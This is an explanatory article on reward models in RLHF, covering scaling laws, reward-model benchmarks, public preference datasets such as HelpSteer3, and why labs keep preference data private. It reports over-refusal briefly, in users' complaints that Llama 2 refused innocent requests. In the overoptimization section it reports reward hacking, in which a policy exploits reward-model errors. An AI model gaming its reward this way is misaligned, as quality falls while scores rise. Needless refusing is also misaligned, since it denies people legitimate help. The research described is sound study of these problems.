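# Domain-specific reward models in RLHF and the scarcity of public preference data

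## What does a reward model do, and why does it need preference data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, to improve qualities such as clarity, helpfulness and safety. Nobody has a formula for those qualities, but a person who reads two answers can usually pick the better one. A collection of these choices can train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce answers that score higher.

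A developer can train one general reward model for every kind of prompt, or several domain-specific ones, each for a single kind of task such as code or safety, with a router that selects which model scores each response. Outsiders have had trouble finding out which approach works better, partly because companies have collected millions of preference judgements but published few of them.

Comparisons are worth collecting because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, for both people and AI models, than writing a good one, as Nathan Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model of the same name, reports that answers sampled from the partly trained model were often competitive with those annotators wrote by hand, which suggested moving effort from writing answers to comparing them.

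### The pipeline

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other vaguely mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the answer about scattering. The label is only relative, and in some pairs both answers are wrong but the chosen one is less wrong. For Llama 2, annotators wrote the prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated the strength of their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

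The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and answer where it used to predict the next word. To turn numbers into choices, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer as

σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

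and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, the probability σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were reversed, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. Two reward models trained separately can therefore score the same answer on quite different scales, which matters when combining them or switching between them.

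In the last step the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving.

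Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, whereas rejection sampling fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This is simpler, but it still requires people or another source to provide the pairs.

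A verifiable reward removes the need for preference pairs because an automatic check supplies the score, such as unit tests for a program or the known answer to an arithmetic problem. Many tasks have no such check. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's social chat characters, says that models for useful work benefit from verifiable signals, while conversational models have ambiguous and subjective goals.

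### On-policy data

Preference data are on-policy when the answers come from the model in training or a recent version of it. In reinforcement learning more broadly, the term covers only data from the very latest weights, but Lambert notes that RLHF practice uses it more loosely, for the current family of models. The loss above trains the reward model only on the kinds of answers in its training pairs. As the policy changes, it produces other kinds of answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. According to *Llama 2*, accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this way, so Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest chat model before each round of tuning. Nie and colleagues describe the same loop at product scale over 15 generations of a model, in which the model is deployed, annotators rank its answers, the reward models are retrained, and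 the next version is trained.

Part of the problem comes from scoring one answer at a time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one is preferred. Even with perfect representations, a reward model would depend on where the answers came from, while this pairwise model would not. With finite data both depend on it, though according to the paper the pairwise model should depend on it much less.

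This is a problem for anyone who relies on public datasets, since the answers in them come from other people's models. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) concludes that one cannot expect a reward model trained on such data to perform well on the target model's answers. Meta mixed open datasets with its own, saw no harm from them, and kept them in the hope of better generalization. But Meta also had more than a million comparisons of its own, so its experience offers little reassurance to a team that has only public data.

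### Overoptimization

A reward model is still imperfect even with fresh data. Overoptimization means training the policy so hard against the reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Reward hacking means the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimized against the proxies, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-N sampling and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, with α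 and β fitted to each setting. The best-of-N peak is at d = α/(2β), and further optimization lowers the gold score.

The peak depends on the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data brought higher gold scores and less overoptimization. In this set-up, training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

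In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. K should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller K limits the gain and a larger one risks overoptimization. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the curve fitted the peak scores closely. For the smallest proxy on noise-free labels, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a plain log M curve.

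Taken at face value, the law implies that cutting the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 10,000 would lower the ceiling by only about a tenth, which would be encouraging for specialist reward models trained on little data. But the theory multiplies M by a factor for how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, so many comparisons about cooking may do little for code. The evidence comes from a model's labels and from reselecting or reweighting sampled answers. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

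### Accuracy, and what it predicts

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%, and good models often score lower than a newcomer might expect. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of the company's own helpfulness test pairs. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where annotators called the chosen answer significantly better, but 54.7% where they marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. Low accuracy can therefore reflect test pairs on which people have little preference.

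*Llama 2* claims that a better reward model directly produces a better chat model when other things are equal, but in practice they rarely have been. *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, tests them on chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

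The successor benchmark comes with the most informative test of the matter. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, (Lambert is one of them) assembled 1,865 prompts in six domains:

- factuality
- precise instruction following, such as answering without the letter u
- mathematics
- safety, meaning correct refusal or compliance
- focus, meaning answers that stay on the question
- ties, where several answers are equally right, as when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow

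In every domain except ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. There is no separate code domain, but the mathematics score correlated well with results on a coding test when the reward models picked among sampled answers.

The team also trained reward models on two public mixtures of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, which had different strengths. With the same starting model, training on Tulu gave 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on focus, while training on Skywork gave 62.9 and 93.7. Training on both gave 73.3 and 88.9, so a single model kept most of each mixture's advantage. The combination also had the best average on every starting model where the team tried all three options. These results are a point in favour of the general reward model.

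To see whether scores predict usefulness, Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 sampled answers. Benchmark score and result correlated at 0.87. Then they used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented model that had so far had only instruction tuning. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a DPO version trained on the Tulu pairs averaged 60.3. Four of the 17 show the pattern:

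| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns average over different tests, so their values are best compared within each column. The two reward models in the top rows gave almost the same results despite an 18-point gap in benchmark score. The Llama-based model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at picking among finished answers, yet PPO against it barely changed the policy's performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 even share a base model, though their later training differs. Prompts also mattered. The reward model trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts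 differ from those in the PPO run, did worse than its benchmark score would suggest. Accuracy still had an effect, since a reward model that scored 6.1 because its labels were deliberately flipped lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Above a moderate level of accuracy, however, the reward model's match to the policy mattered more.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own from the same model lineage as their policy, rather than download the finished model. The advice is sound on this evidence, but following it requires access to the preference data in the recipe.

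Later work supports this. *R-Align* (2026) took two generative reward models (language models that write out a verdict) with similar benchmark accuracy and trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving on outside tests with one reward model and collapsed with the other. One likely reason is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do little harm in training and some even help. Its measures, which weight errors by harm, usually correlate better than accuracy with the trained policy's performance, though the correlation can still be weak. A domain-specific reward model that has only been shown to beat a general one on accuracy may therefore not train a better policy.

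### Lambert's question

The case for specialized reward models came up in July 2023, just after Meta released Llama 2. Meta had trained it with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, but had not released its preference data. Within days, Lambert discussed remaining questions about the model in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. Users were complaining that the model refused innocent requests, such as how to make spicy mayo. Many people blamed too much RLHF, and Lambert thought that risk was real as long as reward models reached only 65–75% accuracy on validation data.

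Lambert also found Llama 2 too weak at code for most of his readers to choose it over ChatGPT, and in discussing this he wrote that he would love to see "domain-specific reward models, such as for code". Elsewhere in the post, he highlighted how Meta divided the scoring. The safety reward model scored answers to prompts tagged as safety-related during data collection, along with any other answers it flagged. Lambert thought it very likely that developers would extend this scheme to more models and more kinds of metadata, or that OpenAI had already done so with GPT-4.

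## Which human preference datasets are public?

In 2023, there were few public comparisons of code for training the code reward model Lambert wanted, apart from votes on forum answers. More have appeared since, but the term "human preference data" covers several quite different kinds of judgement.

The early public datasets include OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and of long answers to questions (the WebGPT data). In April 2022 Anthropic released its helpful and harmless pairs, usually called HH-RLHF. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the first open general-purpose set with human labels. A year later the OpenAssistant project published more than 10,000 branching conversations, which volunteers had rated for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and humour. Researchers at Peking University released PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and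 harmlessness separately.

Forums supply far more data, though their voters were not judging AI answers. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), its creators inferred that readers preferred one comment to another if it was posted later and still earned a higher score. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so its lead probably reflects quality. But people wrote both comments, so the pairs contain none of the mistakes peculiar to language models.

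On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or against both. The latest general release has 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports more than 250,000 votes from it. Meta's Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in several countries. HUMAINE, a leaderboard with 174,000 votes, also records voters' age, country, ethnicity and politics. Besides these details, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists only the two models and the winner for each vote. That is enough to rank models, but training a reward model also requires the prompt and the answers.

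NVIDIA pays annotators to label preference data according to written guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's largest dataset of this kind.

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Summarize | 2020 | 176,625 | Hired labellers | Summaries |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 2021 | 13,333 | Hired labellers | Long answers to questions |
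| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 166,353 | Crowd-workers | English chat |
| SHP | 2022 | 385,000 | Reddit voters | Forum comments |
| Stack Exchange | 2023 | 1,038,480 | Forum voters | Forum answers |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Over 10,000 conversation trees | Volunteers | Multilingual chat |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 7,118, or 9,125 with ties | Paid annotators | English chat |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | Paid annotators, many of them specialists | General, STEM, code and multilingual chat |
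| Arena Human Preference 140K | 2025 | 135,634 | Site visitors | Chat in 126 languages |
| compar:IA | 2026 | Over 250,000 | Site visitors | French chat |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 2026 | 6,390 | Site visitors | Finished websites |

The counts for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Stack Exchange data are Meta's, from 2023.

Whether a company can use a dataset depends on its licence. HH-RLHF (MIT), OpenAssistant (Apache 2.0) and both HelpSteer datasets (CC-BY-4.0) allow commercial use. The compar:IA votes also have open licences. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used only answers from models whose terms allowed commercial use, and it signed a contract with Mistral to release the output of two Mistral models.

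### A private collection of known size

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it reported collecting 1,418,091 comparisons, about 8.5 times as many as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, then the main public set of chat comparisons. Meta's conversations and answers were also longer, averaging 798.5 tokens per example, compared with 251.5 for HH-RLHF's helpfulness examples and 152.5 for its harmlessness examples. In total, Meta had about thirty times as much text.

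Meta's table lists about 1.5 million public comparisons, similar to the number Meta collected itself. Nearly three quarters of the public ones are forum votes from Stack Exchange and SHP (Meta counted only 74,882 from SHP), and another 176,625 compare summaries.

Forum votes are a poor substitute for chat comparisons. Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from the team behind SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. The model agreed with 75.7% of the SHP labels but only 52.8% of Meta's helpfulness labels, barely better than guessing.

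Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy from new batches of comparisons when it stopped collecting them, so more data still helped after a million comparisons, though perhaps by less than before. Under the scaling rule of Aouad and colleagues, using the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3 instead of 1.4 million would lower the ceiling by at most about 13%, if the comparisons in both sets were equally useful.

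### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference has 18,638 general samples, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English, and 4,918 on STEM. NVIDIA took the prompts from real users' chatbot conversations. The general and STEM prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that ends in April 2024. The code and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, before Llama 2 was released.

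Two models answered each prompt, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024, including Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Mistral Large 2. In longer conversations, NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from these models, and annotators judged only the last turn. The replacement made some conversations unnatural, but a check of about a hundred suggested that this was rare.

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited people for the general, STEM and code subsets, and a second vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual subset. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language they annotated. Annotators could search the web but not use language models.

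Under the guidelines, annotators had to judge responses by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They could use length and complexity only to break ties. For code, they also had to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established coding style. Annotators skipped prompts that asked for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, so developers need other data to train a safety reward model.

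Annotators chose a whole number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, or a separate option if both answers were invalid. In the earlier HelpSteer2 work, NVIDIA left out zero to discourage annotators from staying neutral.

Three to five people labelled each HelpSteer3 sample. If any of them called both answers invalid, NVIDIA dropped the sample. Otherwise it kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the sample if those differed by more than two points. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. For example, a sample labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 is dropped because the closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, a tie. NVIDIA included ties in the release but did not train reward models on them.

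### Training on one domain alone

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on individual subsets, all starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested them on RM-Bench, where many of the wrong answers are correct answers with a small error added, and on JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. The scores are percentages, and random guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Samples | RM-Bench, code | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench, coding | JudgeBench, overall |
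|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 68.5 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| General | 18,638 | 63.1 | 77.1 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| All four | 40,476 | 66.1 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 68.9 |

The model trained on code was worse at judging code than the model trained on STEM, which had just over half as many training samples. Removing the code subset from the full mixture raised the RM-Bench code score from 66.1 to 68.4 and left the JudgeBench coding score unchanged. The JudgeBench results are weaker evidence because its coding part has only 42 pairs, so the 12-point gap between the code and STEM models is a difference of five pairs.

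Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is that both benchmarks count only whether a program is correct, while the annotators also considered comments and style. The code specialist's other results on RM-Bench fit this explanation. RM-Bench calls a pair easy when the right answer is also the longer or better formatted one, and hard when the wrong answer has that advantage. The code specialist scored 94.0 on easy pairs, the highest of any model in the comparison, and 52.2 on hard ones. It had apparently learned to favor good presentation, even when the answer was wrong. That preference is a flaw when judging programming puzzles, but some of it is useful for everyday software, where other people have to read the code. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work combine the code subset with data on correctness.

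They did not train a policy with the code specialist, so they compared it with the other reward models only on accuracy. They did train policies with two of the others, and the multilingual model was less useful for training despite being more accurate on RM-Bench. The reward model trained on general, STEM and code data raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. On the coding part of WildBench, another test with real user requests, the first policy improved from 51.7 to 62.0 and the second to 54.7. Each run used the prompts from its reward model's own training data, which may explain part of the difference.

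### Noise, overlap and information

A large dataset can be less useful than a small one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites earlier tests in which Llama-3-70B models trained on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer set scored at most 60% on the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench. The same model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, which has roughly 10,000 prompts. Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in which a smaller Llama model trained on HH-RLHF scored below 55%, which they attributed to noisy labels.

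Label noise is probably only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4 determined the right answers to some Chat-Hard prompts. The answers in HH-RLHF also come from models weak by later standards, so a reward model could learn the dataset's labels well and still misjudge answers from newer models. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, compared with 63.2% of Meta's own. Its training data included open datasets, which may have helped, but it could not have reached 72.0% on held-out pairs if Anthropic's labels were random.

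Published figures for agreement between annotators need the same care. NVIDIA uses a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The raw HelpSteer2-Preference labels scored 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping samples with a wide spread raised this to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. Because this filtering selects labels that agree, 0.489 is the better guide to how often two people judge a pair the same way, though the filtered set may well be better for training. HelpSteer3's figure of 0.890 also comes from filtered labels.

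Annotators agree more on some qualities than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) compares one annotator's ratings with the others' in HelpSteer2, where annotators also rated each answer separately. It finds a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.26 for coherence. A specialist reward model for coherence would therefore learn from much noisier labels than one for correctness.

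Adding up the sizes of public preference datasets overstates the supply, because some of them contain others. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two popular collections for training reward models, both combine HelpSteer2 with other sources, including some with AI-generated labels. Prompts also tend to come from the same few sources. HelpSteer2 used ShareGPT conversations but excluded code and non-English prompts, and HelpSteer3 then took prompts of those kinds from ShareGPT.

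The amount of information in each comparison differs too. When two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a direct comparison can capture differences that separate ratings miss. The strength of a preference adds more. NVIDIA multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

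A pair labeled "much better" then counts three times as much as one labeled "slightly better". On HelpSteer2-Preference, this weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

The method relies on annotators using the scale in the same way, and in HelpSteer3 they may not have. Labels for general, STEM and code prompts cluster around −2 and 2, while the multilingual labels cluster around zero. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less in quality. If the difference comes from how the vendors trained their annotators, the loss gives code pairs more weight than multilingual ones without good reason. Anyone who trains one reward model on several domains, or compares specialist models trained on each, could have the same problem.

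### How much public data is about code?

HelpSteer3 provides 8,857 samples in 14 programming languages. Python accounts for 38.2% of them, while Rust accounts for 1.1%, or about a hundred samples. All the prompts are in English.

Arena Webdev Preferences is newer and closer to how people now use coding models. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes 6,858 comparisons, of which Arena's internal policies allowed the release of 6,390. In each comparison, a user asked for a website, such as a game or a data application, and voted for the better of two versions built by different anonymous models. The data include a record of each model's steps. However, users voted on the website, and a user who liked the layout may never have looked at the code.

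Together these sets contain about 15,000 human comparisons of code or its results, about 1% as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2. The public total is higher because Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena have also gathered people's votes on code, the general Arena release labels which of its conversations involve code, and Stack Exchange has forum votes. Developers can also make preference pairs from unit tests or code commits without human comparisons.

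### Is any open model's human preference data fully open?

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer sets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. The Arena and compar:IA sets are larger, but they come from public voting sites rather than model developers.

In October 2024 NVIDIA released the HelpSteer2-Preference data, a reward model trained on them, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chat model trained against that reward model. The accompanying paper names the vendor and explains the filtering step by step. It also includes the annotation guidelines, which list the priorities in order (following instructions, correctness, formatting, clarity) and define each level of preference. For instance, an annotator should choose "much better" when one answer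 is correct and the other is not.

The full guidelines, which contain more worked examples than the four in the paper, are still missing. The final 7,118 pairs also exclude the tenth of the tasks on which annotators disagreed most, and an outsider would need those tasks to test the filter.

HelpSteer3 has similar gaps. NVIDIA's catalogue page describes individual labels from up to three annotators per sample, although up to five people labelled each one. The paper prints long general guidelines but only summarizes the instructions on code comments and style, and those instructions may explain the code specialist's poor results. It describes how the vendors set pay but gives no rates.

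The preference data for a more recent NVIDIA reward model is less open. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the model on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. NVIDIA created the rest in-house by having a stronger model write bad answers and a weaker one write good answers.

OpenAssistant is a better counterexample to Lambert's statement. In 2023 it released volunteers' conversations and ratings, a reward model, and chat models. Later researchers found its labels noisy, and its models soon fell behind, so Lambert's statement is easier to defend if it is limited to recent, competitive models.

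For those models, the largest gap in the public data is the data used to train the models they started from. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, for example, started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on its own unpublished human preference data.

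## Why do companies rarely publish their preference data?

Companies rarely explain why they keep preference data private. Arena has cited privacy, and NVIDIA has cited a lack of resources. The evidence for other explanations comes mainly from how AI companies treat their data vendors and from Lambert, who bought data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

### Cost

A small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer throws out much of the data from the first weeks, while it and the vendor work out what the labels should look like. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A team new to RLHF may see no improvement but still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it has little confidence in. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and code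 weeks ahead, so a team can't simply postpone collection until its model is ready.

Lambert first estimated in Interconnects that Meta spent $20–25 million on preference data for Llama 2, assuming it paid market rates. He soon lowered the estimate to about $8 million because he had confused prompts with the several comparisons made per prompt. For Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons, the revised estimate works out to about $5.64 each, down from $14–18.

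The corrected figure is still rough. A note on the first post describes the error as a factor of two, whereas the follow-up in Interconnects mentions four turns per prompt, and neither factor reduces $20 million to $8 million. The $5.64 figure mostly reflects the market rates that Lambert assumed, and no one reported paying it. Still, within days LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, cited the estimate as a reason its own release of 33,000 conversations with votes was valuable.

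A $500,000 contract would buy about 89,000 comparisons at $5.64 each, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 contains. Verdict reports that annotations by specialists such as historians and scientists with advanced degrees cost up to $100 each. The price of expert labels matters a great deal to anyone who wants a code reward model. HelpSteer3's code subset has 8,857 samples with at least three labels each, which would cost about $150,000 at $5.64 per label and $2.7 million at $100.

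Few organizations have large collections of preference data because of the high cost, but that does not explain why they keep the data private once the money is spent. Meta gave away the Llama 2 models but withheld the preference data. Lambert estimated that the whole project cost $20–45 million, and his figures put the preference data at between a fifth and two fifths of that.

### Vendor contracts

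A buyer may not be free to publish data it has paid for. Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often prohibit open-sourcing, sometimes in the fine print. He ran into this at Hugging Face, where his team wanted to buy data similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's and share it with other researchers. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, he recalls that legal discussions and corporate loopholes slowed some planned releases and stopped others.

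Vendors have a motive to keep preference data private, since a company that can download a dataset may not order one. The motive is weaker when the data compares answers from the buyer's own model, because other customers would still need comparisons of answers from their own models. Lambert's team could have hired annotators itself instead of using vendors, but he doubted that it had the time or money.

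This account is first-hand, but it comes from one buyer, and Lambert quotes no contract. The default terms are also negotiable. NVIDIA published the HelpSteer2 labels it bought from Scale AI, and Hugging Face published No Robots, a commissioned dataset of written answers rather than comparisons. NVIDIA probably had more bargaining power than most buyers, since Lambert says vendors favour customers with large budgets or influential brands.

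Lambert also writes that the Llama 2 team "definitely wanted to share what the training data was", but that lawyers objected. Meta was being sued over the data behind its original LLaMA model, so the lawyers may have been worried mainly about the web text used to train Llama 2 rather than the preference data.

### Competition

Rivals could use published comparisons to train their own reward models. The evidence that labs withhold data for this reason is indirect. In 2023, Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* why no leading lab let researchers query its reward models. He thought the labs might expect no demand or might fear that access would make their models very easy to reproduce, but he did not know which.

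The way labs treat their data vendors offers more recent evidence. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its founder. According to Verdict, other developers feared that sharing proprietary data with Scale could expose their strategies. On June 16, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer intended to keep the vendor, while Google, Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to distance themselves. Three days later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving too. OpenAI had reduced its reliance on Scale months before, so Meta's investment may only have hastened the break.

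Less than a year later, a breach at one of Meta's suppliers put Meta's own training secrets at risk. In March 2026, attackers used a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library, to breach Mercor, a data company that recruits professionals such as radiologists and corporate lawyers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. The article describes the training methods exposed in the breach as possibly the industry's most closely guarded secrets. But Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* cautions that outsiders did not know how much annotated data or information about the labs' methods had leaked, as opposed to personal data.

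Demand for Mercor's work continued. By July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company wants more clients in Asia, including Chinese model developers. So labs buy from vendors that also work for their rivals, and a vendor can learn what its customers want even if they keep their datasets private.

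These episodes involve many kinds of training data besides preference pairs. A vendor also sees which skills a lab is working on, often before the lab releases a model with them. The labs clearly try to protect that knowledge. They may also keep two-year-old comparisons private to protect it, but that is a guess.

### Privacy and consent

People may type private information into a chatbot, such as details of an illness, their employer's code or another person's name. Arena, then called LMArena, said in an FAQ that it shared prompts, votes and model names but withheld full conversation logs "for privacy and methodological reasons". Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, allowed the company to publish prompts and answers only if users had consented.

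Arena now tells users that it may release their conversations in public datasets or share them privately with companies that develop models. In both cases it first removes identifying details, but software can miss some of them, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have downloaded it. This gives Arena some reason to be more careful about publishing conversations than about sharing them with a few companies, though users may not see the difference the same way.

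Privacy matters most for preferences that companies collect in their own products, as OpenAI has done by showing ChatGPT users two answers and asking them to choose. It matters little for the Llama 2 comparisons, because hired annotators wrote the prompts for Meta to use. A company publishing such data might still have to remove occasional personal details, but it would not need permission from millions of customers.

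### Instructions, model licences and resources

Preference data are much more useful to researchers when they come with the instructions that annotators followed. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course that outsiders normally don't see these instructions. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained with human feedback, but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and put it on his website.

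Instructions to annotators can reveal choices that a company would rather not defend in public, such as how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The comparisons can reveal them too, since a few hundred pairs about medical advice would show fairly clearly what the company wants. The idea that this deters publication is an inference from the secrecy and from OpenAI's deletion, which Lambert does not explain. OpenAI has since published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so it does not keep all such rules secret. But outsiders cannot check whether its annotators received the same rules.

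The licences of other companies' models can also prevent publication. Some developers forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model, so publishing those answers may create legal trouble for both the team that releases them and anyone who uses them. NVIDIA took precautions against this with HelpSteer3, which contains answers from several companies' models. Meta did not have this problem with Llama 2, because its annotators compared answers from Meta's own models.

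NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer2 preferences alongside the ratings but published the ratings first. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they "did not have sufficient resources" for experiments to demonstrate the value of the preferences. NVIDIA could have released the labels without those experiments, but it evidently wanted to show first that the labels were useful. Researchers at other companies may face similar expectations before they can publish a dataset.

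### The dispute over Arena's votes

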